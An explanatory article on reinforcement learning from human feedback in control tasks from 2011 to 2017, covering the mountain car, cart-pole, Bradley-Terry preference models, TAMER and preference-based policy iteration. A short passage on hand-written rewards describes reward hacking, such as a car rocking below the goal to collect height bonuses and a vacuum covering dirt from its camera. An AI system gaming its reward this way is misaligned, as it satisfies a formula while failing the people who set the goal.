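# Learning robot control from human feedback, 2011 to 2017

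## Teaching a controller without writing its reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and error, guided by a reward, a number that scores each step it takes. Usually an engineer writes the rule that produces this number. Learning from human feedback replaces that rule with a person's judgement. Someone watches the program act and either scores what it does or picks the better of two attempts. Between 2011 and 2017 researchers worked on this mainly through control problems, at first small textbook tasks such as balancing a pole, and later robot arms and simulated walking robots. Companies have since made the technique a standard part of training chatbots, but much of its vocabulary comes from this earlier work on control.

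### The mountain car and the cart-pole

The mountain car is a simulated car in a valley, with a goal at the top of the right-hand slope and an engine too weak to climb there directly. The car has to back up the left slope first and then drive forward, so that the speed it gains on the way down carries it to the top. The car's state consists of its position and velocity, and the controller can choose full throttle forward, full throttle in reverse, or no throttle.

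Researchers call a problem of this form a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states (here, every combination of position and velocity), a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. Position alone would not be enough to define the state, because a car at the bottom of the valley may be standing still or moving at top speed.

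In the usual version, the car receives a reward of −1 at every step until it reaches the goal, which ends the run. A policy is the controller's rule for choosing an action in each state, and a trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run. The return is the sum of the rewards along the trajectory. A policy that takes 120 steps has a return of −120 and one that takes 200 has a return of −200, so the best policy reaches the top in the fewest steps, as Sutton and Barto note in *Reinforcement Learning*.

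Many tasks discount later rewards, multiplying each by a further factor γ between 0 and 1:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.99, a car that arrives in 100 steps has a return of about −63, and a car that never arrives has a return of −100 instead of minus infinity. Discounting keeps the sum finite in tasks that have no natural end. With γ = 0, only the next reward counts.

The value function gives the expected return from each state under a given policy. Without discounting, a state from which the car needs 50 more steps has a value of −50, and the state one step earlier has a value of −51. In general, the value of a state is the expected next reward plus the discounted value of the state that follows. Most learning algorithms use this relation to work out long-run consequences from single steps. Value can differ a good deal from apparent progress. A car high on the left slope, about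 to roll down, may be in a better state than one halfway up the right slope, although the second is much nearer the goal.

The other standard task is the inverted pendulum, or cart-pole, in which a controller pushes a cart left or right along a track to keep a pole hinged on top from falling. A run fails when the pole tips past a set angle or the cart leaves the track. One common reward is +1 for every step without failure. Another is 0 until failure and then −1, with discounting, so that a late failure is penalized less than an early one. Under both rewards, it is best to keep the pole up for as long as possible. In related benchmarks, a controller must swing up a hanging pendulum or keep a bicycle upright.

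### Where hand-written rewards go wrong

A small, well-meant change can ruin even a simple reward like −1 per step. Suppose a designer tries to encourage climbing by giving the car positive points at each step for its height. A car that rocks back and forth below the top indefinitely then collects more than one that reaches the goal, because reaching the goal ends the run.

*A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) lists this kind of failure, reward hacking, first among four problems with hand-written rewards. Its example is a robot vacuum cleaner that is rewarded when its camera shows no dirt, and so may cover the dirt up. The designer of the height bonus had a fair reason for adding it, though, because under the plain reward a car that has never reached the top gets no hint about which direction is promising. Adding such hints is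 called reward shaping, and the survey counts the balance between stating the goal and guiding the learner as a second problem.

The remaining two concern the choice of numbers. In a simulated cancer treatment task, the patient's death must be avoided above all else, but an infinite penalty breaks the standard algorithms, so the designer has to choose an arbitrary finite one. When a task has several aims, such as speed and gentleness, the designer often doesn't know how much weight to give each and can only try different weightings to see what behaviour results.

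Robot tasks tend to combine these problems, because a robot has to do the job while staying within the limits of its motors and avoiding obstacles. The reward must also be a function of what its sensors measure. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give the example of scrambling an egg, for which it is unclear what that function would look like. They argue that a simple approximation will often produce behaviour that satisfies the formula but isn't what the person wanted.

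### Judging what one cannot perform

An engineer who cannot write the reward might demonstrate the task to the robot instead. Imitation learning copies the demonstrated behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell formulated in 2000, assumes that the demonstrator is maximising some reward and looks for a reward function that explains the behaviour. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can then use that function to train a policy. The recovered function need not match the demonstrator's own. In the mountain car task, for example, rewards of −1 and −2 per step explain the same good driving, and either would work for training.

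Either way, somebody has to be able to perform the task. Christiano and colleagues point to robots with many degrees of freedom and bodies quite unlike a human's. Few people could coordinate such a robot's joints by hand, but most can see which of two gaits is closer to walking. Learning from preferences is meant for tasks like this, where a person can recognise good behaviour but can't produce it.

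Wirth and colleagues' second objection is that inverse reinforcement learning cannot improve on the demonstrations, because every trajectory comes from the expert and the method cannot obtain feedback on new ones. This is probably too strong. They acknowledge that a few methods allow for imperfect demonstrators, and a policy trained on a reward inferred from clumsy driving might drive better than the demonstrator did, though nobody in this setting checks whether it does.

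Demonstrations and preferences are closely related. *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a preliminary survey from 2013 by Wirth and Fürnkranz, treats a demonstration as an implicit preference for that trajectory over all others. In a preference method, however, the learner generates the behaviour and the person only judges it.

### Scores, comparisons and what they compare

People can judge behaviour in absolute or relative terms. In evaluative feedback, a person gives positive or negative signals while watching an agent act, in the simplest case after single actions. When giving a preference, a person states only that one behaviour is better than another. Numerical ratings contain more information in principle, because they convert easily into preferences for the higher-rated trajectory, while pairwise preferences alone do not yield ratings. Wirth and colleagues doubt that people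 can convey the extra information reliably. Christiano and colleagues found that in some domains comparisons were easier for people to give than scores, and just as useful for learning.

Preferences also differ in what they compare. An action preference compares two actions in the same state. For example, when the car is at rest in the valley, reverse is better than forward. This kind of preference is the easiest for an algorithm to use, because the policy only has to take the preferred action in every state, but it is the hardest for a person to give, because the right answer depends on everything that happens afterwards. A novice who thinks one step ahead would prefer forward. Such short-sighted answers also can't be combined into a good policy, because they don't show how much a gain in one state should count against a loss in another.

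A state preference ranks two situations, such as being high on the left slope and being halfway up the right one. The person no longer has to compare actions but must still predict what each situation leads to. In 2013, Wirth and Fürnkranz defined a state preference as holding whatever action followed in either state. The 2017 survey requires only that some action in the better state beat every action in the worse one, which is closer to the long-run interpretation.

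A trajectory preference, the most widely used form, compares two whole runs. The person sees what happened in each and does not have to predict anything. The algorithm has the harder task of working out which of perhaps hundreds of steps made one run better than the other (the temporal credit assignment problem). This is even harder when the runs start in different places, because the preference may then reflect a lucky start rather than a better policy. Wirth and colleagues knew of no algorithm that could handle such pairs. Christiano and colleagues disagreed, reporting that their system could handle comparisons between short clips, or segments, that generally began in different states.

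### Three routes from preferences to a policy

Wirth and colleagues classify the methods by what the algorithm learns from the expert's answers. Some learn a policy directly. One such method keeps a pool of candidate policies, runs them in pairs, shows the resulting trajectories to the expert and ranks the candidates by how often the expert prefers them. It then generates new candidates from the best ones and repeats the process. Because the method does not learn to score behaviour itself, answers about one pair of policies do not carry over to the next, and the expert has to answer many preference queries.

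Other methods learn a preference model, which predicts which of two actions the expert would choose in a given state. For the mountain car, this could be three small classifiers that compare forward with reverse, forward with no throttle, and reverse with no throttle. In each state, the policy takes the action that the classifiers pick most often.

The third route is to learn a utility function, which scores trajectories so that preferred ones score higher than those they were preferred to. Often the score is a sum over individual steps, and standard reinforcement learning algorithms can then use the function as a learned reward. Wirth and colleagues avoid the word "reward" because the estimate changes as new answers arrive and need not equal the expert's true reward, as long as it leads to the same best policy. Eleven of the fifteen lines of work in their overview table take this route.

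The main advantage of an estimated utility function is that it can score any number of new trajectories without further questions to the expert. This matters because a policy may need thousands of runs to improve, while a person tires after judging a few dozen. But any error in the estimate carries over into the policy's training. Most of the early methods also used a linear function, a weighted sum of features such as the number of steps or the distance covered. In most cases someone had to choose those features in advance, which required some of the expert knowledge that preferences were supposed to make unnecessary.

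### The Bradley-Terry model

To fit a utility function to comparisons, an algorithm needs an assumption about how a person's choices depend on the underlying returns. The simplest is that the person always picks the trajectory with the higher return, but then a single mistaken answer can contradict all the others. A choice model gives a probability instead. The best known is the one that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. For two trajectories with returns R1 and R2:

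P(1 preferred to 2) = exp(R1) / (exp(R1) + exp(R2))

If two trajectories have returns of 3 and 2, the modeled probability that the person chooses the better one is exp(3) / (exp(3) + exp(2)), or 20.09 / 27.47, which is about 0.73. With equal returns the probability is 0.5, and with a gap of 5 it is above 0.99. The model therefore implies that mistakes are common when returns are close and very rare when they are far apart, which may not be true of a given person. Christiano and colleagues compare the model to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference in points predicts who will win.

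Fitting uses the formula to infer a reward from the person's answers. The algorithm starts with some learned reward, computes how probable each answer is under that reward, and adjusts the reward to make those answers more probable. The usual penalty for each answer is the negative logarithm of its probability. If the learned reward gives returns of 3 and 2 and the person preferred the first trajectory, the penalty is 0.31. If the person preferred the second, the penalty is 1.31, and the adjustment moves the two returns closer together.

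Adding the same constant to both returns changes nothing. With a constant c, each exponential is multiplied by exp(c), and the factor cancels:

exp(R1 + c) / (exp(R1 + c) + exp(R2 + c)) = exp(R1) / (exp(R1) + exp(R2))

Returns of 103 and 102 also give a probability of 0.73. Comparisons therefore reveal only differences in return, so Christiano and colleagues had to set the absolute level by convention, shifting their learned rewards to an average of zero. Scale does affect the probability. Multiplying returns of 3 and 2 by ten, to 30 and 20, raises it to more than 0.9999.

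Comparisons between clips of equal length do not determine the reward's overall level. They cannot distinguish a reward of −1 per step from a reward of +1 per step, because switching between the two changes both clips' totals by the same amount. The level can matter a great deal once a policy trains on the learned reward. On the mountain car task, where the run ends when the car reaches the goal, −1 per step makes it best to get there quickly, while +1 per step makes it best never to arrive.

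### Experts made of software

Many of the "experts" in this literature were programs. These simulated experts answer preference queries using a criterion the researchers already know, usually the benchmark's own reward function, which the researchers hide from the learner. On the mountain car problem, for example, the program can count the steps in two runs, pick the shorter, and tell the learner only which run is preferred. Wirth and colleagues found that, apart from a handful of robot and game applications, nearly all the methods they reviewed had been tested on classic toy problems with preferences computed this way from numerical returns.

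Researchers had good reasons to have a program answer the queries instead of a person. A program answers thousands of queries at no cost and gives the same answers each time, so researchers can repeat an experiment or compare two algorithms on equal terms. They can also add errors at a known rate to see their effect. Most importantly, because the true reward exists, they can use it to score the final policy and compare the result with that of ordinary reinforcement learning with full access to the reward. They have no such measure when a person has a goal that nobody has written down.

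Wirth and colleagues report that, with a simulated expert, leading methods typically needed between 5 and 40 preferences to find an optimal policy on the classic tasks. This shows that the algorithms use information efficiently, but it is weak evidence about how many answers a person would have to give. The simulated expert's answers are computed from a reward over states and actions that the learner can observe, while a person may respond to something outside the state description, change their mind halfway through, or find two runs impossible to compare. A simulated expert also requires a reward that somebody has already managed to write, so success with one leaves open whether the method works on the tasks that motivated it.

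In experiments that Wilson and colleagues published in 2012, a program answered the learner's questions. Wirth and Fürnkranz pointed out the following year that this program had access to the policy the learner was trying to find. Christiano and colleagues later wrote that it was not clear whether the method could work with real human feedback.

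## Scoring an agent's actions as it moves, 2008 to 2012

W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone, at the University of Texas at Austin, worked with human trainers from the start. Their system TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement) lets a person train an agent by watching it act and pressing one key for approval and another for disapproval. A few earlier projects had used similar signals. In 2006, for example, Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal had people train an agent in a virtual kitchen and added each trainer's signal to the task's reward. *TAMER* (Knox and Stone, 2008) dropped the task's reward and had the agent learn to predict what the trainer would approve of.

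### From key presses to a policy

The method assumes that a trainer has a function H(s, a) in mind, the feedback he or she would give to action a in state s. The program fits an estimate of this function, written Ĥ, by supervised learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to predict labels from examples. Each example here is a state and an action, and the label is the feedback. At every time step, the program goes through the same short cycle:

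1. It adds up the key presses since the last step into one number, h. Pressing a key several times makes the feedback stronger.
2. If h is 0, it leaves the model unchanged, because the trainer may be satisfied or may not be paying attention.
3. Otherwise it compares h with the model's prediction for the action in question and adjusts the model to reduce the error.
4. It observes the new state, predicts the feedback for each available action and takes the action with the highest prediction.

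Knox and Stone used a linear model. If f is the list of feature values and w the list of weights, the prediction is w · f and the adjustment is

w ← w + α (h − w · f) f

where α is a small step size. In Tetris, one feature is the change in the number of holes, meaning empty cells with a block somewhere above them. Suppose that all weights start at 0, a placement opens two holes, and the trainer presses the negative key once. With h = −1 and α = 0.01, the weight on holes becomes −0.02. This feature now contributes −0.04 to the prediction for any placement that would open two more holes and nothing for one that opens none, so the agent starts to avoid holes.

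The agent chooses the action for which it predicts the best immediate feedback, without considering later feedback, which amounts to reinforcement learning with a discount factor of 0. Knox and Stone justify this by arguing that the trainer has already considered an action's later effects. Someone who sees the car back up the left slope can approve at once, knowing that the speed will help later, whereas the task's reward is −1 for good and bad moves alike. (Knox and Stone (2014) explored a further reason, that people's feedback tends to be positive, which causes problems in tasks with an end point if the agent looks far ahead.) The design therefore depends heavily on the trainer's foresight, and a trainer who punished the car for backing away from the goal would teach it to stay in the valley.

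An agent that always takes the action with the highest predicted rating can still try new ones. If the trainer keeps punishing an action, its predicted rating falls until another action ranks higher, and the agent tries that one instead. This fails if the trainer doesn't know about the best action.

### Which action did the trainer mean?

A Tetris agent places less than one piece per second, so a trainer can judge each placement separately. But in the mountain car task, the agent acts every 150 milliseconds, so it has made several more moves by the time a person notices a bad one and presses a key. In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) therefore divided the credit for each key press among recent time steps, in proportion to the probability that the trainer meant each one.

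The calculation starts from a probability density f(x) for the delay x between an action and the response to it. The credit for a step that began t₁ seconds before the key press and ended t₀ seconds before it is the area under the density between those times:

credit = ∫ f(x) dx, from t₀ to t₁

As an illustration, the paper plots a density labelled gamma(2.0, 0.28). It does not name the two parameters, but if they are the shape and the scale in seconds, the density is

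f(x) = (x / 0.28²) exp(−x / 0.28)

This density peaks at a delay of 0.28 seconds and has a mean of 0.56 seconds. The area under it from 0 to t is 1 − (1 + t/0.28) exp(−t/0.28), which is 0.53 at half a second and 0.87 at one second. If steps last half a second and the key press comes at the end of a step, that step receives 53% of the credit, the one before it 34%, and all earlier steps together 13%.

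The program then multiplies each step's features by that step's credit, adds the results into a single list, and uses this list as f in the update above. Steps with more credit therefore affect the weights more.

For the mountain car, Knox and Stone used a simpler density, uniform between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds, because they held that nobody can respond in less than 0.2 seconds. If steps last 150 milliseconds and the trainer presses a key at the end of one, that step gets no credit, the one before it gets 25%, and the two before that get 37.5% each. The method assumes that the trainer had a single action in mind. Knox and Stone accepted that this would sometimes be wrong, for instance when a person approves of a short sequence of moves, but they expected little harm because the credit is already spread over neighbouring steps.

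### Tetris

Nine people trained Tetris agents. Five were well versed in artificial intelligence, and four had no background in computer science. Knox and Stone read the second group instructions that allowed about 10 minutes for practice and 15 for the experiment. The instructions emailed to the first group also offered a choice of Russian vodka or dinner as a prize for the best agent. No trainer knew which features the agent used or how it learned.

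By the third game, the agents cleared an average of about 66 lines. Most programs that learned from the game's score alone were still playing at random then. The quickest of these programs, a relational reinforcement learning system, cleared about 5 lines in its third game and needed 120 games to reach 50. Knox and Stone concluded that TAMER learned more than ten times as fast as the best autonomous learners. But they took the other programs' figures from other researchers' publications, and noted that the designers of the relational system had rejected a version that cleared about 42 lines in its third game because by the fifth it had forgotten most of what it had learned. TAMER's lead in the first few games was therefore smaller than their comparison suggests, although its agents' play did not deteriorate in the same way.

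Over thousands of games, the order reversed. A genetic algorithm, which varies its best players and keeps the variations that do well, reached 586,103 lines per game after 3,000 games. Another program reached 348,895 after 5,000 games. Most of the human trainers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game, saying they didn't think they could improve the agent further.

Some of the far stronger programs used the same features and the same kind of linear function. Knox and Stone suspected that small, constant updates limited TAMER's performance, or that a linear function could represent an excellent policy but not a trainer's feedback. Some evidence suggests that the features mattered too. In *Interactive Shaping of a Tetris Agent Using the TAMER Framework* (2009), Knox and Stone informally observed that a good trainer could get an agent to clear five to ten times as many lines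 after they increased the number of features from 21 to 46 for a public demonstration. Even with a tenfold gain, the agents would clear hundreds of times fewer lines than the genetic algorithm.

### The mountain car

Nineteen people, four of them without a computer science background, trained mountain car agents. Each trained three agents for 20 runs apiece, and Knox and Stone treated the first agent as practice. If a run takes around 120 steps, 20 runs last about six minutes. Knox and Stone told the students and researchers in artificial intelligence to drive the car themselves first, until they knew what a nearly optimal run looked like. These trainers could therefore have demonstrated the task, so the experiment doesn't test the harder case in which people can recognise good behaviour but can't demonstrate it.

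Knox and Stone compared the agents with Sarsa(λ), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that learns an action value Q(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the current policy afterwards. After each step, it computes a target:

reward + γ Q(next state, next action)

Sarsa(λ) then moves Q(s, a) part of the way towards this target, and λ controls how far the correction extends to earlier steps. The algorithm is close enough to TAMER that Knox and Stone published instructions for converting Sarsa(λ) into TAMER. The programmer sets γ and λ to 0, replaces the reward with the human signal, skips the update when there is no signal, and always takes the action with the highest prediction.

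They tuned one version of Sarsa(λ) for the best total reward over 3 runs and another for the best total over 20. On average, the human-trained agents did better than the first version throughout. They led the second version for the first five runs, then roughly matched it, and earned more total reward over all 20. Agents trained by the best five trainers consistently beat both versions of Sarsa(λ), while those trained by the worst five did somewhat worse than the version tuned for 20 runs. The four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the other fifteen.

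With longer training, many autonomous learners outperformed TAMER on this task as well. One cause was that trainers settled for a car that reached the goal when it could have got there much faster, although their instructions had warned against this.

### Adding the task's own reward

If a task already has a reward function, an agent could learn quickly from the trainer's feedback and then keep improving from the reward. Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, tested eight ways of doing this on the mountain car task. In each case, a person finished training first, and Sarsa(λ) then learned from the task's reward with the fixed model Ĥ as a guide. The reward alone defined success, so the person now gave hints about a goal that someone else had already specified.

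They used the feedback models of two of the nineteen trainers, an average one and the best, and let each agent learn for 500 runs. Among the least successful methods, adding Ĥ as an extra feature made performance worse with both models, and offering TAMER's choice as an extra action made it much worse with the average trainer's model. Starting Sarsa(λ) with action values copied from Ĥ helped only slightly.

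The methods that worked best gave the human model a strong influence at first and then gradually withdrew it, multiplying its weight by 0.98 after each run. After 100 runs, about 13% of the original weight remained. The most effective method, later named action biasing, adds the weighted prediction to the action value only while the agent is choosing what to do:

chosen action = the a with the highest Q(s, a) + β Ĥ(s, a)

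Here β is the weight. The agent tries the actions that the trainer favoured but evaluates them by the task's reward, so the trainer's mistakes do not distort its value estimates. A similar method, control sharing, uses TAMER's action with probability β and Sarsa(λ)'s action otherwise.

The initial action values also affected learning. On its own, Sarsa(λ) learned best when all action values started at 0. This is optimistic, because every real return on the mountain car is negative, and it encourages the agent to try everything. With the human model, this optimism backfired because the agent first tried the actions that the trainer favoured, so their values fell first and the untried actions then looked better. Starting all values at about −120, roughly the return of a decent policy from a difficult position, solved the problem, since good actions then rose in value when the agent tried them.

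With these lower starting values, action biasing and control sharing earned more total reward than both Sarsa(λ) and the TAMER agents, even those taught by the best trainer. Most of the successful combinations also performed better at the end of 500 runs than Sarsa(λ) did at the end of 1,000, so they improved final performance as well as learning speed.

Knox and Stone (2012), in *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, repeated the test with the four best methods and added the cart-pole task. They used a feedback model that one of the two researchers had trained. They compared each combination with Sarsa(λ) alone and TAMER alone on average reward over all runs and on performance at the end.

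| Method | What the human model affects | Mountain car | Cart-pole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action biasing | The scores used to choose an action | Better than both on both measures | Better than both on both measures |
| Control sharing | The choice itself, with probability β | Better than both on both measures | Better than both on both measures |
| Q augmentation | The scores used to choose an action and to update Q | Better than Sarsa(λ) on both measures, better than TAMER at the end | Better than both on both measures, but by less |
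| Reward shaping | The task's reward, to which it adds β Ĥ(s, a) | Better than Sarsa(λ) on both measures, better than TAMER at the end | No significant change from Sarsa(λ) |

Reward shaping, the method researchers had most often suggested for human feedback, came last. Knox and Stone argue that this is because it guides the agent's choices only indirectly, by changing the reward from which the agent learns what each action is worth. Action biasing and control sharing guide the choices directly, without changing the reward. They also worked over a wider range of values for β, which matters because an engineer won't know the best value for a new task in advance.

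Andrew Ng and colleagues had proved in 1999 that a fixed bonus is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged only if it equals the difference in some score between the new state and the old one. In one of the methods that failed in 2010, Knox and Stone built such a bonus by scoring each state with the highest feedback that Ĥ predicted there. The bonus had almost no effect. They inferred that trainers' feedback mostly shows which action is better in a given state and contains little about which states are better. They also allowed that the trainers might have adapted to TAMER, which did not use that kind of information.

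### Stepping in during learning

The 2012 paper also let a trainer intervene while Sarsa(λ) was already learning. A weight that simply shrinks over time does not suit this case, because feedback may arrive late and may concern only part of the task. Knox and Stone therefore kept a record for each feature of how recently the trainer had been active in situations where that feature applied. Each record lies between 0 and 1, rises during training and decays afterwards. If e is the list of records and f the current features, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the weight is

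β = c (e · f) / (sum of f)

with c a constant that sets the maximum. For action biasing on the mountain car, c was 100. A situation close to recent training might have a ratio of 0.9 and so a weight of 90, while an unfamiliar one with a ratio of 0.05 would have a weight of 5. Without further feedback, the weight falls towards 0 everywhere and the agent is left with ordinary reinforcement learning.

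One of the two authors did all the training, in sessions of about 8 minutes for the mountain car and 15 for the cart-pole. Both action biasing and control sharing earned more reward than Sarsa(λ) alone, whether training began at once or after 20 to 25 runs of independent learning. The gain was smallest for control sharing on the cart-pole with a late start, where the agent still earned almost twice as much reward as with Sarsa(λ) alone. Knox and Stone could not show statistical significance with only three sessions per condition, and the trainer was not a typical user because he had helped invent the method.

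### An arm that reads muscle signals

TAMER rates every available action and takes the best, which is easy with three throttle settings. A robot's joint can turn at any speed within a range, which gives too many actions to rate one by one. In 2011 Pilarski, Dawson and colleagues, most of them at the University of Alberta, used human feedback to train a controller for joints like this in *Online Human Training of a Myoelectric Prosthesis Controller via Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning*. A myoelectric prosthesis is an artificial limb that moves in response to electrical activity in the wearer's muscles. Such limbs often need repeated calibration in a clinic, and the researchers wanted wearers to be able to adjust them by approving or disapproving of how the limb moved.

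Actor-critic learning divides the work between two parts of a program. The actor is the policy. For each joint, it draws a speed at random from a normal distribution, whose mean μ and standard deviation σ depend on the current state. The critic estimates the value V(s) of each state. After every step, the program computes how much better or worse things went than the critic expected:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

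Here r is the reward, s the old state and s′ the new one. Suppose the critic values the old state at 2.0 and the new one at 2.1, with γ = 0.99. A reward of 0.5 gives δ = 0.58, which means the outcome was better than the critic predicted, and a reward of −0.5 gives δ = −0.42. The critic raises its estimate for the old state when δ is positive and lowers it when δ is negative. The actor also uses δ to adjust its mean. If it drew a speed of 60 when the mean was 40, a positive δ raises the mean and a negative one lowers it.

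The standard deviation, σ, changes as well. It shrinks when an action close to the mean turns out better than expected, making the movement more precise, and grows when a distant action does, making the actor explore more widely. Like Sarsa(λ), the program also applies part of each correction to the steps just before.

Unlike TAMER, this method treated a person's signal as a reward to add up over time. In practice, it discounted later rewards steeply. It updated once for every 5 milliseconds of recorded signal, so with γ = 0.99, a reward half a second away counted for about 37% as much as an immediate one.

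The muscle signals came from one able-bodied person, who wore electrodes over the biceps, the triceps and the muscles that bend and straighten the wrist. On a cue every ten seconds, the subject reached, relaxed or pulled back the arm. The researchers recorded about five minutes of signals for training and, on a different day, another five for testing. They smoothed the four signals and reduced them to two: biceps minus triceps, and wrist flexors minus wrist extensors. These two signals and the current angles of the elbow and wrist made up the state. The controller had to set the speeds of those two joints in a simulated robot arm so that they reached the right angles for each movement. It trained on each joint separately before controlling both.

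In one experiment, a program gave a reward of +1 when both joints were within 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) of their targets and −0.5 otherwise. Training lasted 750,000 steps. In the other, a person watched the arm on a screen with the target position drawn over it and pressed keys to give +0.5 or −0.5. The reward was 0 at all other times. This training lasted 300,000 steps and took less than ten minutes of the person's time.

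People respond in seconds and the program learned in milliseconds, so Pilarski and colleagues let the reward from each key press fade over the steps that followed it. They reported that learning did not settle down without this extension. TAMER does the reverse, assigning credit to the steps before the key press. The formula printed in the Pilarski paper keeps only 1% of the reward from one step to the next, which would reduce 0.5 to 0.005 within 5 milliseconds. That seems far too fast to bridge a gap of seconds, so the figure may be a misprint.

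Both controllers kept the joints at or near their targets most of the time, on both the training recordings and the new ones. Pilarski and colleagues showed this in plots of the joint angles but gave no overall score, so the size of any difference between the two is hard to judge. The human-trained arm tended to settle consistently a little above or below some targets. Pilarski and colleagues attributed this to the trainer's own judgement of when the position was good enough, and saw it as an advantage for a wearer with personal preferences. The targets here were known in advance, though, and a simple program could check whether the arm had reached them. The experiment therefore shows that sparse human feedback can replace a written reward on a task where the reward is easy to write.

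Pilarski and colleagues also identified a risk in letting the arm keep learning from its wearer. If the person becomes inconsistent or stops rewarding a movement, δ grows, σ rises with it, and a good policy may deteriorate. Their experiment could not show how a wearer would cope with this, because it used recorded muscle signals and nobody had to move the arm and judge it at the same time. *Simultaneous Control and Human Feedback in the Training of a Robotic Agent* (Mathewson and Pilarski, 2016) later extended the method to a person doing both at once.

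## Ranking actions on the pendulum and the mountain car, 2011 to 2012

Knox and Stone's trainers scored one action at a time, but a group at Marburg University and the Technical University of Darmstadt built a learner that needs only comparisons between actions. Cheng, Fürnkranz and colleagues (2011), in *Preference-Based Policy Iteration*, tested it on the pendulum, the mountain car and a simulated cancer treatment. Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2012) published a journal version with a mathematical framework and further results, *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning: A Formal Framework and a Policy Iteration Algorithm*. In both papers, a program computed all the preferences, with no human feedback.

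### Trying every action in a simulator

The method modifies an algorithm that Lagoudakis and Parr (2003), in *Reinforcement Learning as Classification*, had tried on pendulum balancing and bicycle riding. Their algorithm, a form of approximate policy iteration, starts from a random policy and improves it in rounds. It needs a simulator that can start from any chosen state. Each round goes as follows:

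1. The program picks a sample of states, for example 100 combinations of position and velocity.
2. In each state it tries every action. After that first action it follows the current policy until the run ends or reaches a maximum length. A run of this kind is a roll-out.
3. It repeats the roll-outs for each action and averages the returns.
4. If a statistical test shows that one action is better than every other, the program stores the state and that action as a training example.
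5. It trains a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, to predict the best action in any state. This classifier is the policy for the next round.

In the roll-outs, an action's ranking depends on how well the current policy does afterwards, and that policy may be poor. Backing the car up the left slope looks useless if the policy then wastes the speed gained. The comparisons become more reliable as the policy improves, but Fürnkranz and colleagues left open when such local comparisons are enough to find the best policy overall.

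Preference-based policy iteration changes the last two steps. The program stores an example for every pair of actions whose results clearly differ and trains a label ranker, which puts all the actions in order for a given state.

### A state with no clear winner

Suppose that the mountain car has four throttle settings and that roll-outs from one state give these results:

| Action | Average return | Standard error |
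|---|---|---|
| a1 | −64 | 1 |
| a2 | −60 | 4 |
| a3 | −68 | 1 |
| a4 | −72 | 4 |

The standard error indicates how far chance may have moved the average. The standard error of the difference between two averages is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. In this example, a difference counts as clear if it is more than twice its standard error.

Action a1 beats a3 by 4, with a standard error of √(1 + 1), or 1.4, and a2 beats a4 by 12, with a standard error of √(16 + 16), or 5.7. Both results are clear because each difference is more than twice its standard error. The other four pairs each have a standard error of √(1 + 16), or 4.1, so a clear result would require a gap of more than 8.2. None of them is clear, since the largest gap is 8.

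Although a2 has the highest average, it is not clearly better than a1 or a3. Ordinary policy iteration therefore finds no winner and discards the state and all its roll-outs. The ranking method keeps two training examples, "a1 is better than a3" and "a2 is better than a4". The two methods differ most when two actions tie for best, because more roll-outs will not produce a winner, even if both actions are far better than the rest.

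### From pairs to a ranking

Label ranking means ordering a fixed set of labels for each new input. Here the input is a state and the labels are the actions. Cheng and colleagues trained one model for each pair of actions, as in the earlier example of three throttle settings. This takes k(k − 1)/2 models for k actions, or 136 for seventeen.

In a new state, each model divides one vote between the two actions it compares. For a car at rest in the valley, reverse might get 0.8 of the vote against forward and 0.7 against no throttle, while no throttle might get 0.6 against forward. The totals are then 1.5 for reverse, 0.9 for no throttle and 0.6 for forward, so the policy chooses reverse.

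A ranking lacks the exact values that a learner like Sarsa(λ) estimates, but it provides more than just the best action. For example, the program could use the second-ranked action to explore. Training time depends mainly on how many preferences the program has collected. Storage is the main limit, because the number of models grows with the square of the number of actions. Fürnkranz and colleagues advised against this type of ranker for very large sets of actions, which would rule out a finely divided range of joint speeds.

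### Three to seventeen actions

Both papers took their tasks and their measure of success from *Rollout Sampling Approximate Policy Iteration* (Dimitrakakis and Lagoudakis, 2008), which sought equally good policies from fewer roll-outs. A policy succeeded on the pendulum if it kept the pole up for more than 1,000 steps (100 simulated seconds), and on the mountain car if it reached the goal in fewer than 75 steps.

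Cheng and colleagues divided the same range of forces into 3, 5, 9 or 17 levels to make it rarer for one action to be clearly best. They also added random noise of up to 0.2 in either direction to each action, on a scale from −1 to 1. With 17 levels, neighbouring actions are only 0.125 apart, so the noise is often larger than the difference between them.

The experiments compared three learners. The first was ordinary policy iteration. The second trained a label ranker only on comparisons between a clear winner and the other actions. The third, the full method, trained the ranker on every pair of actions in which one was clearly better. Comparing the second learner with the other two shows whether any gain comes from the ranker or from the extra comparisons.

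Each learner ran 750 times per task, ten times with each of 75 combinations of settings. The combinations covered five numbers of sampled states and five numbers of roll-outs, each from 10 to 200, and three levels of statistical strictness. As the number of actions grew, ordinary policy iteration and the intermediate version succeeded less often, while the full method's success rate stayed roughly constant. The full method also typically needed fewer simulated steps to reach a given success rate. Since the intermediate version declined too, the extra comparisons must account for most of the advantage.

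Fürnkranz and colleagues later reported how much of the data each method could use. The table gives the average share of sampled states that produced at least one training example and the share of all possible action pairs that did.

| Task | Actions | States used, ordinary | States used, ranking | Pairs used, ordinary | Pairs used, ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 3 | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.39 | 0.63 |
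| Pendulum | 5 | 0.40 | 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.58 |
| Pendulum | 9 | 0.27 | 0.78 | 0.06 | 0.54 |
| Mountain car | 3 | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| Mountain car | 5 | 0.23 | 0.51 | 0.09 | 0.31 |
| Mountain car | 9 | 0.15 | 0.54 | 0.03 | 0.28 |

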